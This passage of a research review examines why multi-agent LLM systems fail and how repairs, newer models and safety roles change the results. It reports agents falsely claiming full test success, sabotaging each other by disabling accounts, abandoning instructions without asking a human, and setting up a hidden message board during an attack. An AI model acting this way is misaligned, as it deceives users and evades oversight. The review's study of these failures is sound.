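The gain of 15.6 percentage points comes from five more successful programs, 13 rather than 8. Fisher's exact test, which calculates how often chance alone would produce a difference at least this large, gives a p-value of about 0.29. That test treats the two sets of runs as unrelated, although the tasks were the same. A paired test gives about 0.06 in the most favourable case, where the loop gained five programs and lost none. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, the loop solved about three more.

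It is also unclear which change caused the improvement. In their main text, Cemri and colleagues attribute the 15.6-point gain to a new step that checks the program against the high-level aim of the task, but in their appendix they attribute it to the loop. A developer would draw different lessons from these explanations, because a better check finds more faults, while a loop sends known faults back to the programmer. A loop also gives the system more attempts, so some of the gain could come from extra computing. In the main text, the researchers attribute the first 9.4 points to clearer roles, but they changed the tester's instructions at the same time.

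The evidence from AG2 is stronger, because the researchers ran each version six times on the same 200 problems from GSM-Plus. A restructured prompt with a section on verification raised accuracy from 84.25% to 89.00% with GPT-4o and from 84.75% to 89.75% with GPT-4. The spread between repetitions was only one to two points. The researchers also replaced AG2's original pair of agents with a problem solver, a coder and a verifier, and let only the verifier end the conversation. Accuracy was then 88.83% with GPT-4o (p = 0.03) but only 85.50% with GPT-4 (p = 0.4).

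If the researchers used the usual Wilcoxon test for paired repetitions, 0.03 is the smallest p-value six pairs can give, and it means the new version scored higher in all six. That is good evidence of a gain on these 200 problems, but not on others. Unlike the old prompt, the new one also told the agents to answer "None" if a problem lacked necessary data. GSM-Plus deliberately includes such problems, so part of the gain may have come from telling the agents what answer the test expected.

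Both changes also reduced the number of failure labels in both systems. Cemri and colleagues conclude from the labels that rearranging the agents worked better than rewriting the prompts. In AG2, however, the new prompt gave higher accuracy than the rearrangement with both models, clearly so with GPT-4, so fewer labels don't guarantee more right answers. They cite these experiments to support their view that design matters most, but in their appendix they call the effects inconsistent and the ChatDev improvements not substantial.

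### Repairing handoffs

Some handoffs fail because the receiving software can't read the message. In *AgentFixer*, Mulian, Galanti and colleagues (2026) attribute about 38% of task failures in CUGA, IBM's multi-agent system for business tasks, to such parsing errors. In one case, a message named a field "applications" when the next agent expected "available_apps". They built fifteen detectors for problems such as broken formats and contradictory instructions, and used the findings to rewrite CUGA's prompts, giving each variable the same name everywhere and correcting examples that contradicted the instructions.

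They tested the new prompts on 204 web tasks and counted a task as solved if one of three attempts succeeded. The rate rose from 47% to 52% with GPT-4o, from 38% to 46% with Llama 4 and from 35% to 42% with Mistral Medium. Averaged over single attempts, the gains were only three or four points. In a separate count of individual tasks, the gains for the two smaller models were also more modest, and both could be chance. Llama 4 gained 12 tasks and lost 4, and Mistral gained 8 and lost 2. GPT-4o gained 10 and lost 1, which is hard to explain by chance (p of about 0.01).

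Even by the higher figures, the new prompts removed only about a tenth of the failures, far less than the 38% that parsing errors caused. The two shares come from different tasks, but some gap is to be expected because a run that gets past a format error can still fail later.

A readable message may still lack a fact that the next agent needs. *BRIDGE* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a controller that monitors handoffs during a run. It requires a list of the facts each agent must supply and which agents need them. It checks the messages for three kinds of gap: a fact that nobody has supplied, a fact that went to the wrong agent, and a fact that the right agent received but did not use.

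The researchers first tested possible repairs offline. They damaged a handoff in a recorded run and let the run continue twice, once with the repair and once without. The controller uses only repairs that helped often enough in these tests, and it checks that the repair has closed the gap before it releases the message. This table compares its success rates with those of two simpler methods:

| Benchmark and model | No repair | Ask other agents to clarify | Agent refines its own message | BRIDGE |
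|---|---|---|---|---|
| SILO-BENCH, DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | 63.3% | 61.1% | 63.3% | 75.6% |
| SILO-BENCH, GPT-5.6-Terra | 68.9% | 65.6% | 64.4% | 77.8% |
| TeamBench, DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | 48.9% | 53.3% | 51.1% | 60.0% |
| TeamBench, GPT-5.6-Terra | 46.7% | 48.9% | 47.8% | 52.2% |

Both gains on SILO-BENCH, where agents have to exchange information to solve a problem, are statistically significant (p = 0.027 and p = 0.0007). The TeamBench percentages are consistent with 90 runs per method, which would make the smaller gain there a difference of only five runs.

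Choosing when to intervene mattered as much as the repairs. When Su and colleagues had the controller intervene at every gap, DeepSeek's success rate on SILO-BENCH fell to 56.7%, below the rate with no repair. Most gaps were harmless, and 87.5% of the repairs the controller skipped would have changed nothing.

The repair also had to match the type of gap. Showing a fact again to an agent that had received but not used it rescued about half of the runs with that fault. The same repair did nothing when the fact had never arrived. Asking for a fact that an agent already had could distract the agent. These experiments support MAST's distinction between ignored input and withheld information, even if annotators find the two hard to tell apart.

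### Reminders and checks during a run

In their work on AdaMAST, Cemri and colleagues used lists of failure modes as reminders. During each software repair, they made SWE-agent, running on GPT-5, pause after exploring the code, after the first edits and before submitting. At each pause it reviewed its recent steps, either in free text or against one of two lists: the fourteen MAST modes or a list that AdaMAST had derived from traces. They also tried both lists in Claude Code with a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and ran that test three times.

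| Reminder | SWE-agent, 50 runs solved | Claude Code, 150 runs solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25 (50%) | 96 (64.0%) |
| Free-text reflection | 30 (60%) | – |
| MAST modes | 34 (68%) | 101 (67.3%) |
| Induced codes | 35 (70%) | 106 (70.7%) |

Judging by these results, a developer who already has MAST would gain little from an induced list. The difference between the two lists is one task in SWE-agent and five runs out of 150 in Claude Code. In SWE-agent, pausing to reflect helped about as much as then adding a list to reflect on. But with a single run of 50 tasks, even the difference between 30 and 34 could be luck. In the three Claude Code tests, the induced codes did better than having no reminder, by five tasks, four tasks and one task.

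The reminders removed some failures but not others. Untidy patches were the main fault in 13 of SWE-agent's runs without reminders and in none with the induced codes, but superficial testing went from 12 runs to 14. In one of the Claude Code experiments, the agent ran only some of the tests and reported full success in 21 of 50 sessions without a reminder, and in 23 with a list that included this exact failure. Proper testing takes an agent more work than tidying a patch. The induced codes mostly helped Claude Code succeed more often on tasks it already solved occasionally. They didn't lead it to reliably solve any task it had never solved before.

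SWE-agent and Claude Code are single agents, so these results concern checking rather than teamwork. The same study provides some evidence on teams. It used an automatic search, in which a program repeatedly rewrites an agent system and keeps the best-scoring versions. The agents ran on GPT-5.4-mini throughout. On 655 competition problems held back from the search, the starting design scored 84.6%. The search reached 87.9% when the program received free-text feedback on failures, 89.5% with MAST and 91.9% with induced codes. The winning design uses four different solvers, a verifier and up to two rounds of refinement. It can make up to 25 model calls per problem, so extra computing may account for some of the gain. Each search also ran only once.

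It isn't clear that the codes helped the search. In a smaller test on 30 mathematics problems, Cemri and colleagues gave the program the same diagnosis either as codes or as a prose summary. Over three searches, average accuracy was 56.7% with the codes and 61.1% with the prose, a difference within the noise. The diagnosis seems to be useful whatever its format.

In the largest test, *Dittany* (Sun, Shao and colleagues, 2026) used checks from outside the agents to repair 30 multi-agent applications with 300 tasks each, all on DeepSeek V4 Flash. Its software turns each request into a list of required results, with conditions that each must meet, and checks the results as they appear. If one fails, the software repeats that step or adds missing work, and keeps everything that is still valid. For example, a travel planner with a $3,000 budget combined lodging for $2,880 with transport for $720,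 which were each valid alone but cost $3,600 together. Dittany kept the route and the transport and searched for cheaper lodging.

Dittany's repairs raised success from 58.0% to 84.8% and token use by about 18%. Twenty-four applications improved, two stayed the same and four got worse. A stock-analysis application went from 2.7% to 98.7%, mostly because it began including a required measure of volatility that it had been leaving out, though it could have calculated it from prices it already had. Developers can give Dittany checking procedures and repair templates for their field, so some of the improvement comes from adding knowledge about the task, not just from organising the agents better.

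Retrying was much less effective in the same applications. Letting the system reflect on its failure and retry raised success to 63.5%, and returning to an earlier checkpoint left it at 58.2%. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) reports a related experiment in which plain retries rescued 16% of flagged runs and sending arithmetic to a calculator was not reliably better.

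### Making one agent responsible for the whole

A team can finish its task and still neglect something that no agent was assigned to watch. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, using five Claude models and about 30 runs for each combination of model and arrangement. Each had to write a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. The program should catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000, and discharging one cost $500.

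No program can meet both goals. Of the 100 test patients, 28 have sepsis, and treating 27 of them without a single false alarm already costs an average of $1,445:

(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445

The agents therefore had to choose between safety and cost. With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's programs caught a share of cases 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's programs did. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7, 35 with Opus 4.6, and about five or less with the other two models.

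To find out why, Srinivasan and colleagues had a language model read the transcripts. The model marked whether any agent had tested the finished program on real data, noticed that the program was missing patients, and tried to fix it. Agents in teams did these things less often. Some noticed the harm but ignored it, explained it away or left it to another agent. The researchers call this diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on why people in a group are less likely to step in than someone alone.

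They then calculated how much of the gap these behaviours could explain. Across all five models, the single agent caught 24.1 points more cases than the team. Allowing for whether anyone had tested the program reduced the gap to 18.4 points. Also allowing for whether anyone had noticed harm reduced it to 16.8 points, and adding whether anyone had tried a fix reduced it to 3.9. Together, the three behaviours account for 84% of the gap.

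The 84% figure is a correlation, because the researchers randomly assigned the arrangements but only observed the behaviours. The annotating model also knew how each run had ended, though it had to support every mark with a quotation. On a second task, a news recommender meant to avoid misinformation, the same behaviours explained only 16% of the gap.

This table shows how far each change improved on the ordinary team, averaged over the five models:

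| Arrangement | Sepsis cases caught | Misinformation kept out |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat | +12.5 points (not significant) | +4.3 points |
| Safety lead | +26.4 points | +1.5 points (not significant) |
| Safety document | +15.2 points | +5.3 points |
| Safety lead and document | +31.8 points | +8.5 points |
| Single agent instead of a team | +24.1 points | +12.4 points |

The safety lead was one of the eight programmers, who was responsible for the safety of the whole program and had permission to change any file. In the sepsis task, teams with a lead tested and repaired their programs much as a single agent did. The document, in which the manager set out safety requirements before dividing up the work, hardly changed how often agents tested the program, but it seems to have made each programmer more cautious. These different effects would explain why teams with both a lead and the document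 were the most reliable.

Group chat let the agents raise problems, but no agent had the job of looking for them. It closed most of the gap for Mythos Preview agents and none of it for Opus 4.6 agents. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help either, even when the reviewers were told to consider the safety of the whole system. Telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for that safety also did not reliably help. Making one agent responsible worked better, as diffusion of responsibility would predict.

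The sepsis score is flawed because a program can catch every case by treating everyone. With Mythos Preview, the catch rate of the team with both a lead and a document was about 25 points higher than the single agent's, but the team's program probably also treated more people who didn't have sepsis. It was more cautious, but not necessarily better.

### How much failure remained

The safety gaps can't be converted into task failures, but the other results can:

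| Repair | Failed before | Failed after | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| New prompts in CUGA, GPT-4o | 53% | 48% | 9% |
| BRIDGE on TeamBench, GPT-5.6-Terra | 53.3% | 47.8% | 10% |
| Induced codes in Claude Code | 36.0% | 29.3% | 19% |
| Review loop in ChatDev, small programs | 75.0% | 59.4% | 21% |
| New prompt in AG2, GPT-4o | 15.8% | 11.0% | 30% |
| BRIDGE on SILO-BENCH, DeepSeek | 36.7% | 24.4% | 33% |
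| Induced codes in SWE-agent | 50% | 30% | 40% |
| Automatic redesign, competition problems | 15.4% | 8.1% | 47% |
| Dittany, 30 applications | 42.0% | 15.2% | 64% |

These shares probably overstate somewhat how well repairs work, since researchers are more likely to publish repairs that succeed. They also don't measure how much failure generally comes from design, because a better repair might remove more.

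The model may not be the cause of every failure that remains, either. ChatDev still failed on 19 of 32 small programs after its best repair, and another design might have succeeded on some of them. Repairs also cause new failures. Of the 1,372 tasks that failed with Dittany, 431 had succeeded without it.

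## Do better models remove these failures?

MAST's percentages come from runs on models from 2024 and early 2025, plus one batch on a coding model from 2023, so they can't show how common each failure mode is in a system built today. Tests on newer models suggest that some of the failures become less common while others persist. With stronger models, agents forget less and more often do what their own reasoning calls for, but they still approve wrong results. They send each other more relevant messages but often read them too late. When each agent holds a different part of the evidence, groups on most models still choose badly, though groups on one recent model usually choose well.

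### One agent, three models

Sebin and colleagues used MAST's modes to label 310 runs of one fault-diagnosing agent: 100 with Gemini-3-Flash, 105 with Kimi-K2 and 105 with GPT-OSS-120B. All three models date from the second half of 2025, so the study compares stronger models with weaker ones more than newer models with older ones.

The study also tested a single agent rather than a team. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (Jha, Arora and colleagues, 2026) describes what appear to be the same runs (35 tasks with three runs each make 105), in which one agent alternates between reasoning and calling tools. The results are therefore evidence about checking, stopping and memory, but not about anything that happens between agents.

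| | Gemini-3-Flash | Kimi-K2 | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| True causes found, on average | 75.5% | 28.6% | 12.4% |
| Failure modes per failed run | 2.6 | 4.7 | 5.3 |
| Incorrect verification, failed runs | 66% | 83% | 94% |
| Incorrect verification, successful runs | 14% | 43% | 50% |
| Lost conversation history | 0% | 7% | 24% |
| Reasoning-action mismatch | 31% | 92% | 94% |

The 92% for Kimi-K2 is a share of failed runs, while Sebin and colleagues give the other figures in the last row simply as shares of traces.

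Gemini-3-Flash's average run took in 5.4 million input tokens, compared with about 1 million for Kimi-K2 and 0.2 million for GPT-OSS-120B. It had more opportunities to go wrong, so shorter runs can't explain its low failure counts. Lost history follows the same pattern as in the MAST runs, where it almost disappeared when Qwen replaced CodeLlama.

Sebin and colleagues class five failure modes as fatal, meaning they appear mainly in failed runs: failing to recognise when to stop, stopping too early, losing history, drifting off the task and not asking for clarification. Kimi-K2 had particular trouble with stopping. In failed runs, it stopped too early 46 percentage points more often than in successful runs, and failed to recognise when to stop 43 points more often. It drifted off the task in about a quarter of its failed runs, typically when a tool returned a minor error and the agent began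 to debug its own scripts instead of investigating the fault.

Incorrect verification is on both their fatal and their recoverable lists, and the figures from Jha and colleagues show why. With the two weaker models, it occurred in about half of the successful runs but was far more common in failed ones. Part of this gap comes from the definition, because a check that accepts a wrong diagnosis counts as incorrect, while an equally careless check of a right diagnosis may go unnoticed. Sebin and colleagues don't say who or what assigned the labels, so it is unclear whether the annotator knew how each run had ended.

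Step repetition barely distinguishes successful runs from failed ones. With Gemini-3-Flash, it occurred in 71% of successful runs and 59% of failed ones. Sebin and colleagues explain this as useful rechecking. But when Jha and colleagues examined repeated tool calls, they found that most were retries of failed calls, and they found no case in which looking at the same data twice advanced the diagnosis.

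Jha and colleagues also report overall shares for MAST's categories as though they came from their own runs. These match the published MAST shares almost exactly, and they include labels for ignoring another agent's input, which an agent working alone can't do. The numbers almost certainly come from MAST's collection, so they can't support the claim that a redesign would eliminate the causes of over two thirds of the failures in Jha and colleagues' runs.

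The redesign itself is more convincing. Ordinary software decides which component to examine next and records the findings, while the model judges one component at a time. On a score that gives credit only when at least two of three runs succeed, the redesign raised GPT-OSS-120B from 5.7% to 79.4%. Gemini-3-Flash scored 74.3% with the old design and 92.1% with the new one, so changing the design helped GPT-OSS-120B about as much as switching to the better model did. The new design also includes prompts and filters based on expert knowledge of such faults, so better control of the agent may not explain the whole gain.

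Some weaknesses persisted in strong models. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.5 abandoned their stated plans in more than half of cases, much like agents running on the smaller o4-mini.

### Groups that have to pool their facts

Psychologists devised the hidden-profile task in the 1980s to study how groups of people make decisions. All members know the same facts favouring a wrong option, and each also knows something the others don't. The right option becomes clear only when they combine what they know, and nobody tells them that their information differs.

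These tasks test language-model agents for withheld information and ignored input, two of the rarest labels in MAST. They test for these failures better than labelling can, because the researchers decide in advance which agent holds which fact.

Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, collected 65 of these tasks in a benchmark called HiddenBench. In one, four agents choose between three places of refuge. They all know that West City and East Town are well supplied and that a mudslide blocks the walking trails to North Hill. The other facts are divided up:

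- One agent knows that the river is just below the bridge to West City.
- Another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water.
- A third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel to East Town.
- The fourth knows that a massive fire is blocking the truck.

Together these facts rule out the bridge and the tunnel. North Hill also has a driveway, so it is the right choice.

Across 15 models, groups chose correctly 30.1% of the time, compared with 80.7% for a single agent that had all the facts. Gemini-2.5-Pro groups did best, at 67.1%. Neither a model's size nor its accuracy when working alone reliably predicted how well its groups did. The GPT-5 versions were not much better in groups than the smaller GPT-4.1-mini. With reasoning set to a minimum, GPT-5 groups scored 75 points below a single agent with all the facts.

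The agents could combine facts once they had them. When Li and colleagues made each agent put everything it knew into its first message, accuracy on 18 of the tasks rose from 3.7% to 92.6% with GPT-4.1 and from 17.3% to 98.2% with Gemini-2.5-Flash. Under a milder rule, each agent shared one or two relevant facts and gave a reason why the leading option might be wrong before the group voted, and accuracy rose to 80.0% and 72.7% respectively. These gains are probably inflated, because the same models scored about 32% and 55% on much larger sets of these tasks without either rule. The scores with the rules are still far above those.

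A repair that helps one model can hurt another. On three tasks, telling one of four GPT-4.1 agents to disagree raised accuracy from 23.3% to 49.2%. With Gemini-2.5-Flash, the same instruction lowered accuracy from 88.9% to 30.6%. Developers who change models would therefore have to retest old repairs.

Mansuri and colleagues offer a reason why better reasoning might not help. They describe a group with three rates:

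- c is how often an agent that disagrees with the majority states the majority's answer anyway.
- a is how often that agent also gives the majority's answer when asked in private.
- γ is how often agents that see disagreement switch to the right answer, minus how often they switch away from it.

When almost everyone starts out wrong, each round of discussion multiplies the share of agents with the right answer by

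1 − c × a + (1 − c) × γ

This is greater than 1, so that the correct minority grows, only if

c < γ / (γ + a)

With γ = 0.6 and a = 0.5, the minority grows as long as agents suppress less than about 55% of their disagreements. If a rises to 0.9, the limit falls to 40%.

The researchers estimated these rates for nine models, some of them from 2026. Models that reason before answering suppressed disagreement less often than the older GPT-4o-mini, but they adopted the majority's answer so readily that their limit was even lower. They also tended to share the evidence that supported their own answer. Although GPT-4o-mini was weaker, its groups more often brought out the decisive evidence and gained more from discussion. When Mansuri and colleagues switched off reasoning in a reasoning model, the gain from discussion increased.

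These agents could send only an answer and at most one clue per message, with no room for argument, so the result may not carry over to free discussion. The predicted link between suppressed disagreement and smaller gains was also unclear on one of the four benchmarks. Finally, a group that gains more from discussion is not necessarily more accurate.

The best evidence that a newer model can overcome the problem comes from Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026). In 400 runs per model, groups of four agents discussed two options, such as job candidates or properties, and then voted. Groups running Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time. Groups running the other models scored between 17% and 36%, although single agents with all the facts were right nearly every time. Random guessing would have been right half the time, so groups on most models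 still followed the misleading shared evidence after discussion.

With 400 discussions per model, chance could shift a result by at most about five points either way, so it doesn't explain Mythos 5's lead. Anthropic reports that performance rises with model intelligence, but most of the rise comes in a single jump. Even groups of Mythos 5 agents did worse than one agent with all the facts, so a developer who can give one agent all the facts should still do so.

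To pool facts, an agent has to believe a lone dissenter. Anthropic also tested whether agents are too trusting. An agent had to make ten to fifteen decisions, such as which route to take, based on reports from four scripted scouts, one of which sometimes lied. The reports overlapped, so the agent could find the liar by comparing them. As the lies became more frequent, the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%, while Mythos 5's stayed near 85%. Anthropic warns that making agents more trusting in general would stop them dismissing dissenters but make them easier to deceive, and that making them more sceptical would do the reverse. Mythos 5 did best on both tests, so a model can get better at both.

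### Agents that share code

Khatua and colleagues found that in CooperBench, pairs of agents on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded about half as often as one agent. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test on newer models. Each of two agents receives a different developer's request to change the same software. In complementary tasks, the changes have to fit together, which they don't if, for example, one agent's function returns a list and the other agent's code expects a dictionary. In contradictory tasks, both requests affect the same lines, and the agents need a joint design that satisfies both.

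The table shows how often Claude Opus 4.8 satisfied both requests.

| Arrangement | 50 contradictory tasks | 35 complementary tasks |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62% | 86% |
| Two agents, one after the other | 54% | 77% |
| Two agents at once, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% |
| Two agents at once, aware of each other but without messages | 26% | 60% |
| Two agents at once, with the best message system | 32% | 77% |
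| Two agents at once, with messages and both requests visible | 56% | 83% |

The fall from 62% to 16% is weak evidence about the model's ability, because Mediratta and colleagues chose tasks in which separate solutions can't simply be combined. An agent that doesn't know about the other request has no reason to allow for it, and a human programmer in that position would often fail too.

The message condition is a fairer test of coordination. Pairs solved 27 of the 35 complementary tasks and the single agent solved 30, a much smaller gap than in CooperBench, though the tasks differ. On contradictory tasks, pairs solved about half as many as the single agent. Tests of three other recent models with two coding tools showed the same pattern on contradictory tasks, where success averaged 60% for one agent and 27% for pairs that exchanged messages at set points.

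The messages seem to have improved. Khatua and colleagues often found them vague or inaccurate, whereas 88% of the Opus 4.8 conversations on contradictory tasks were about the code that both agents needed to change, and in 59% the agents reached a concrete agreement. But agents left about a third of the messages unread, and they read fewer than a quarter before making their own first edit, because they checked for messages mainly at the beginning and end of a turn. A framework might fix this without a better model by inserting each new message into the recipient's record as soon as it arrives.

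Timely reading wouldn't prevent every failure, because some pairs agreed on a correct design and still failed. In some of these runs, each agent left the merging to the other. When both agents could see both requests, they usually agreed on who would own the disputed code. Runs with an agreed owner succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 29% without one. The experimenters didn't assign ownership at random, so easier tasks may explain part of the difference. In 15% of those conversations, the agents agreed to let one of them do everything.

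Giving agents more information can also make failures more common. In runs where agents took turns without a history of earlier edits, one agent overwrote the other's work in 15% of handoffs. Adding the history raised that share to 30%. The transcripts suggest that when code is labelled as someone else's edit, an agent often treats it as a failed attempt at its own task. Without the label, it sometimes accepts the same code as part of the program and builds on it.

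Anthropic tested much larger teams, giving 10 to 80 agents twelve hours to build a text-based fantasy game. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and all of them shared a forum and a code repository. Anthropic measured how many proposed changes the team merged into the main version and how much of the code in each agent's files came from other agents.

Teams on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 merged few of their changes. With 80 agents, they proposed 876 and 980 changes respectively but left most open, often because the changes conflicted. Teams on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, but they avoided conflicts by rarely working on the same files. Only teams on Sonnet 5, the newest of the five models, both shared files and merged their changes.

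Avoiding shared files isn't necessarily a failure, since human teams also divide up a program to avoid interfering with each other's work. It is a failure when the parts don't fit together, but neither measure tracks that. Better merging also did not produce a good game. All the games were too fast for a human player and had interfaces that Anthropic calls inscrutable.

The instructions made little difference, whether Anthropic simply asked the agents to form teams, gave them set roles such as programmer and play tester, or made one agent the chief executive and had it assign the work. Srinivasan and colleagues got better results by putting one agent in charge of safety, but that agent had a specific thing to check, whereas a chief executive agent may know no better than the others what makes a game enjoyable.

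### Does coordination come with capability?

Newer Claude models merged more changes and were harder to deceive, and Mythos 5 groups pooled facts far better than any others. These results could mean that coordination improves as models do, and that the remaining failures will disappear in a few generations. Anthropic instead interprets the results as showing that coordination does not naturally follow from intelligence, so developers will have to train for it and build systems that support it.

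Anthropic's interpretation fits the details better. Mythos Preview worked less well on shared files than Sonnet 5, which belongs to a smaller line of models, so general capability doesn't seem to be enough. The HiddenBench results also support this, since models' accuracy when working alone was a poor predictor of their accuracy in groups.

Anthropic gave three copies of a model conflicting instructions. Each had to rewrite the same program in a different programming language, and none was told about the others. Agents on every model soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage them, for example by disabling their accounts. In 120 runs per model, 98% of the Mythos 5 runs ended in a truce, while most runs on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. But the Mythos models' greater skill also helped their agents fight, and they often locked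 the others out before making peace.

Even when agents reach a truce, it may fail the users. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents agreed to compare the speed of the three versions, and the agents whose versions were slower then abandoned their own instructions. It would have been better to pause and ask a human, as the agents did in many other truces.

Still, the evidence against the first reading is limited. Most of it comes from one company's models, and a newer model usually differs from its predecessor in size, training data and training methods at once. The jump with Mythos 5 could come from general intelligence or from training with other agents. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Will Anderson of the Cooperative AI Foundation points out that AI companies already train agents to work under an orchestrator, and he thinks Anthropic probably does too. To separate the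 two explanations, a company would have to compare the same model with and without such training.

Teams do less badly when their members don't depend on each other. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that a team scored 86.6% on the web-research benchmark BrowseComp, while the best single agent scored 83.7%. The team therefore had about a sixth fewer failures. In a search for security flaws, 45 cooperating agents running Mythos Preview found 266 flaws, while agents that searched separately found 21. But the cooperating agents used four times as many tokens and could search anywhere in the code. Within the directories assigned to the separate agents, both methods found about the same number of flaws per token.

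As of August 2026, Anderson had found multi-agent tests in hardly any system cards, so few of them could help settle whether better models remove these failures. The exceptions were some basic tests for Claude Opus 5 and a simulated market in which agents run competing vending machines.

### Identical agents make identical choices

Agents that share a model and have similar instructions often make the same choice, even when they have countless options. In an early version of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their first code branch the same name. In a writing workshop, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission", although nobody had suggested a subject. When Anthropic asked a team to build something impressive, over half of the agents chose one of two projects and ran into similar failures.

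None of these choices is wrong in itself, but they cause harm when agents compete for something scarce. Anthropic had agents submit jobs to a system with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate. They all wrote programs that requested a slot about 30 times a second, and in one run the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117. An annotator who read one agent's trace might mark step repetition, but would miss that every other agent was doing the same thing.

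Anthropic gives no rates by model for this behaviour, so these cases don't show whether newer models are more or less prone to it. Even if a better model made each agent less likely to err, the agents could still all make the remaining errors at the same time. Anthropic expects agents' behaviour to vary more in real use, where they have different histories and run on models from different companies.

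Agents can also copy each other's bad decisions. Anderson describes how OpenAI agents that attacked the company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test set up a hidden message board. One agent reasoned in its chain of thought (the text a model writes while working towards an action) that it should continue the attack because its peers were. Anderson cautions that the agents that found the board were probably already looking for ways to cheat, so it is unclear how much they influenced each other.

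Anderson recommends monitoring agents with a different model, ideally from another family. The same advice could apply to verifiers. If the Gomoku programmer and tester run on the same model, the tester may overlook the diagonal the programmer forgot, and so may a second tester on that model.
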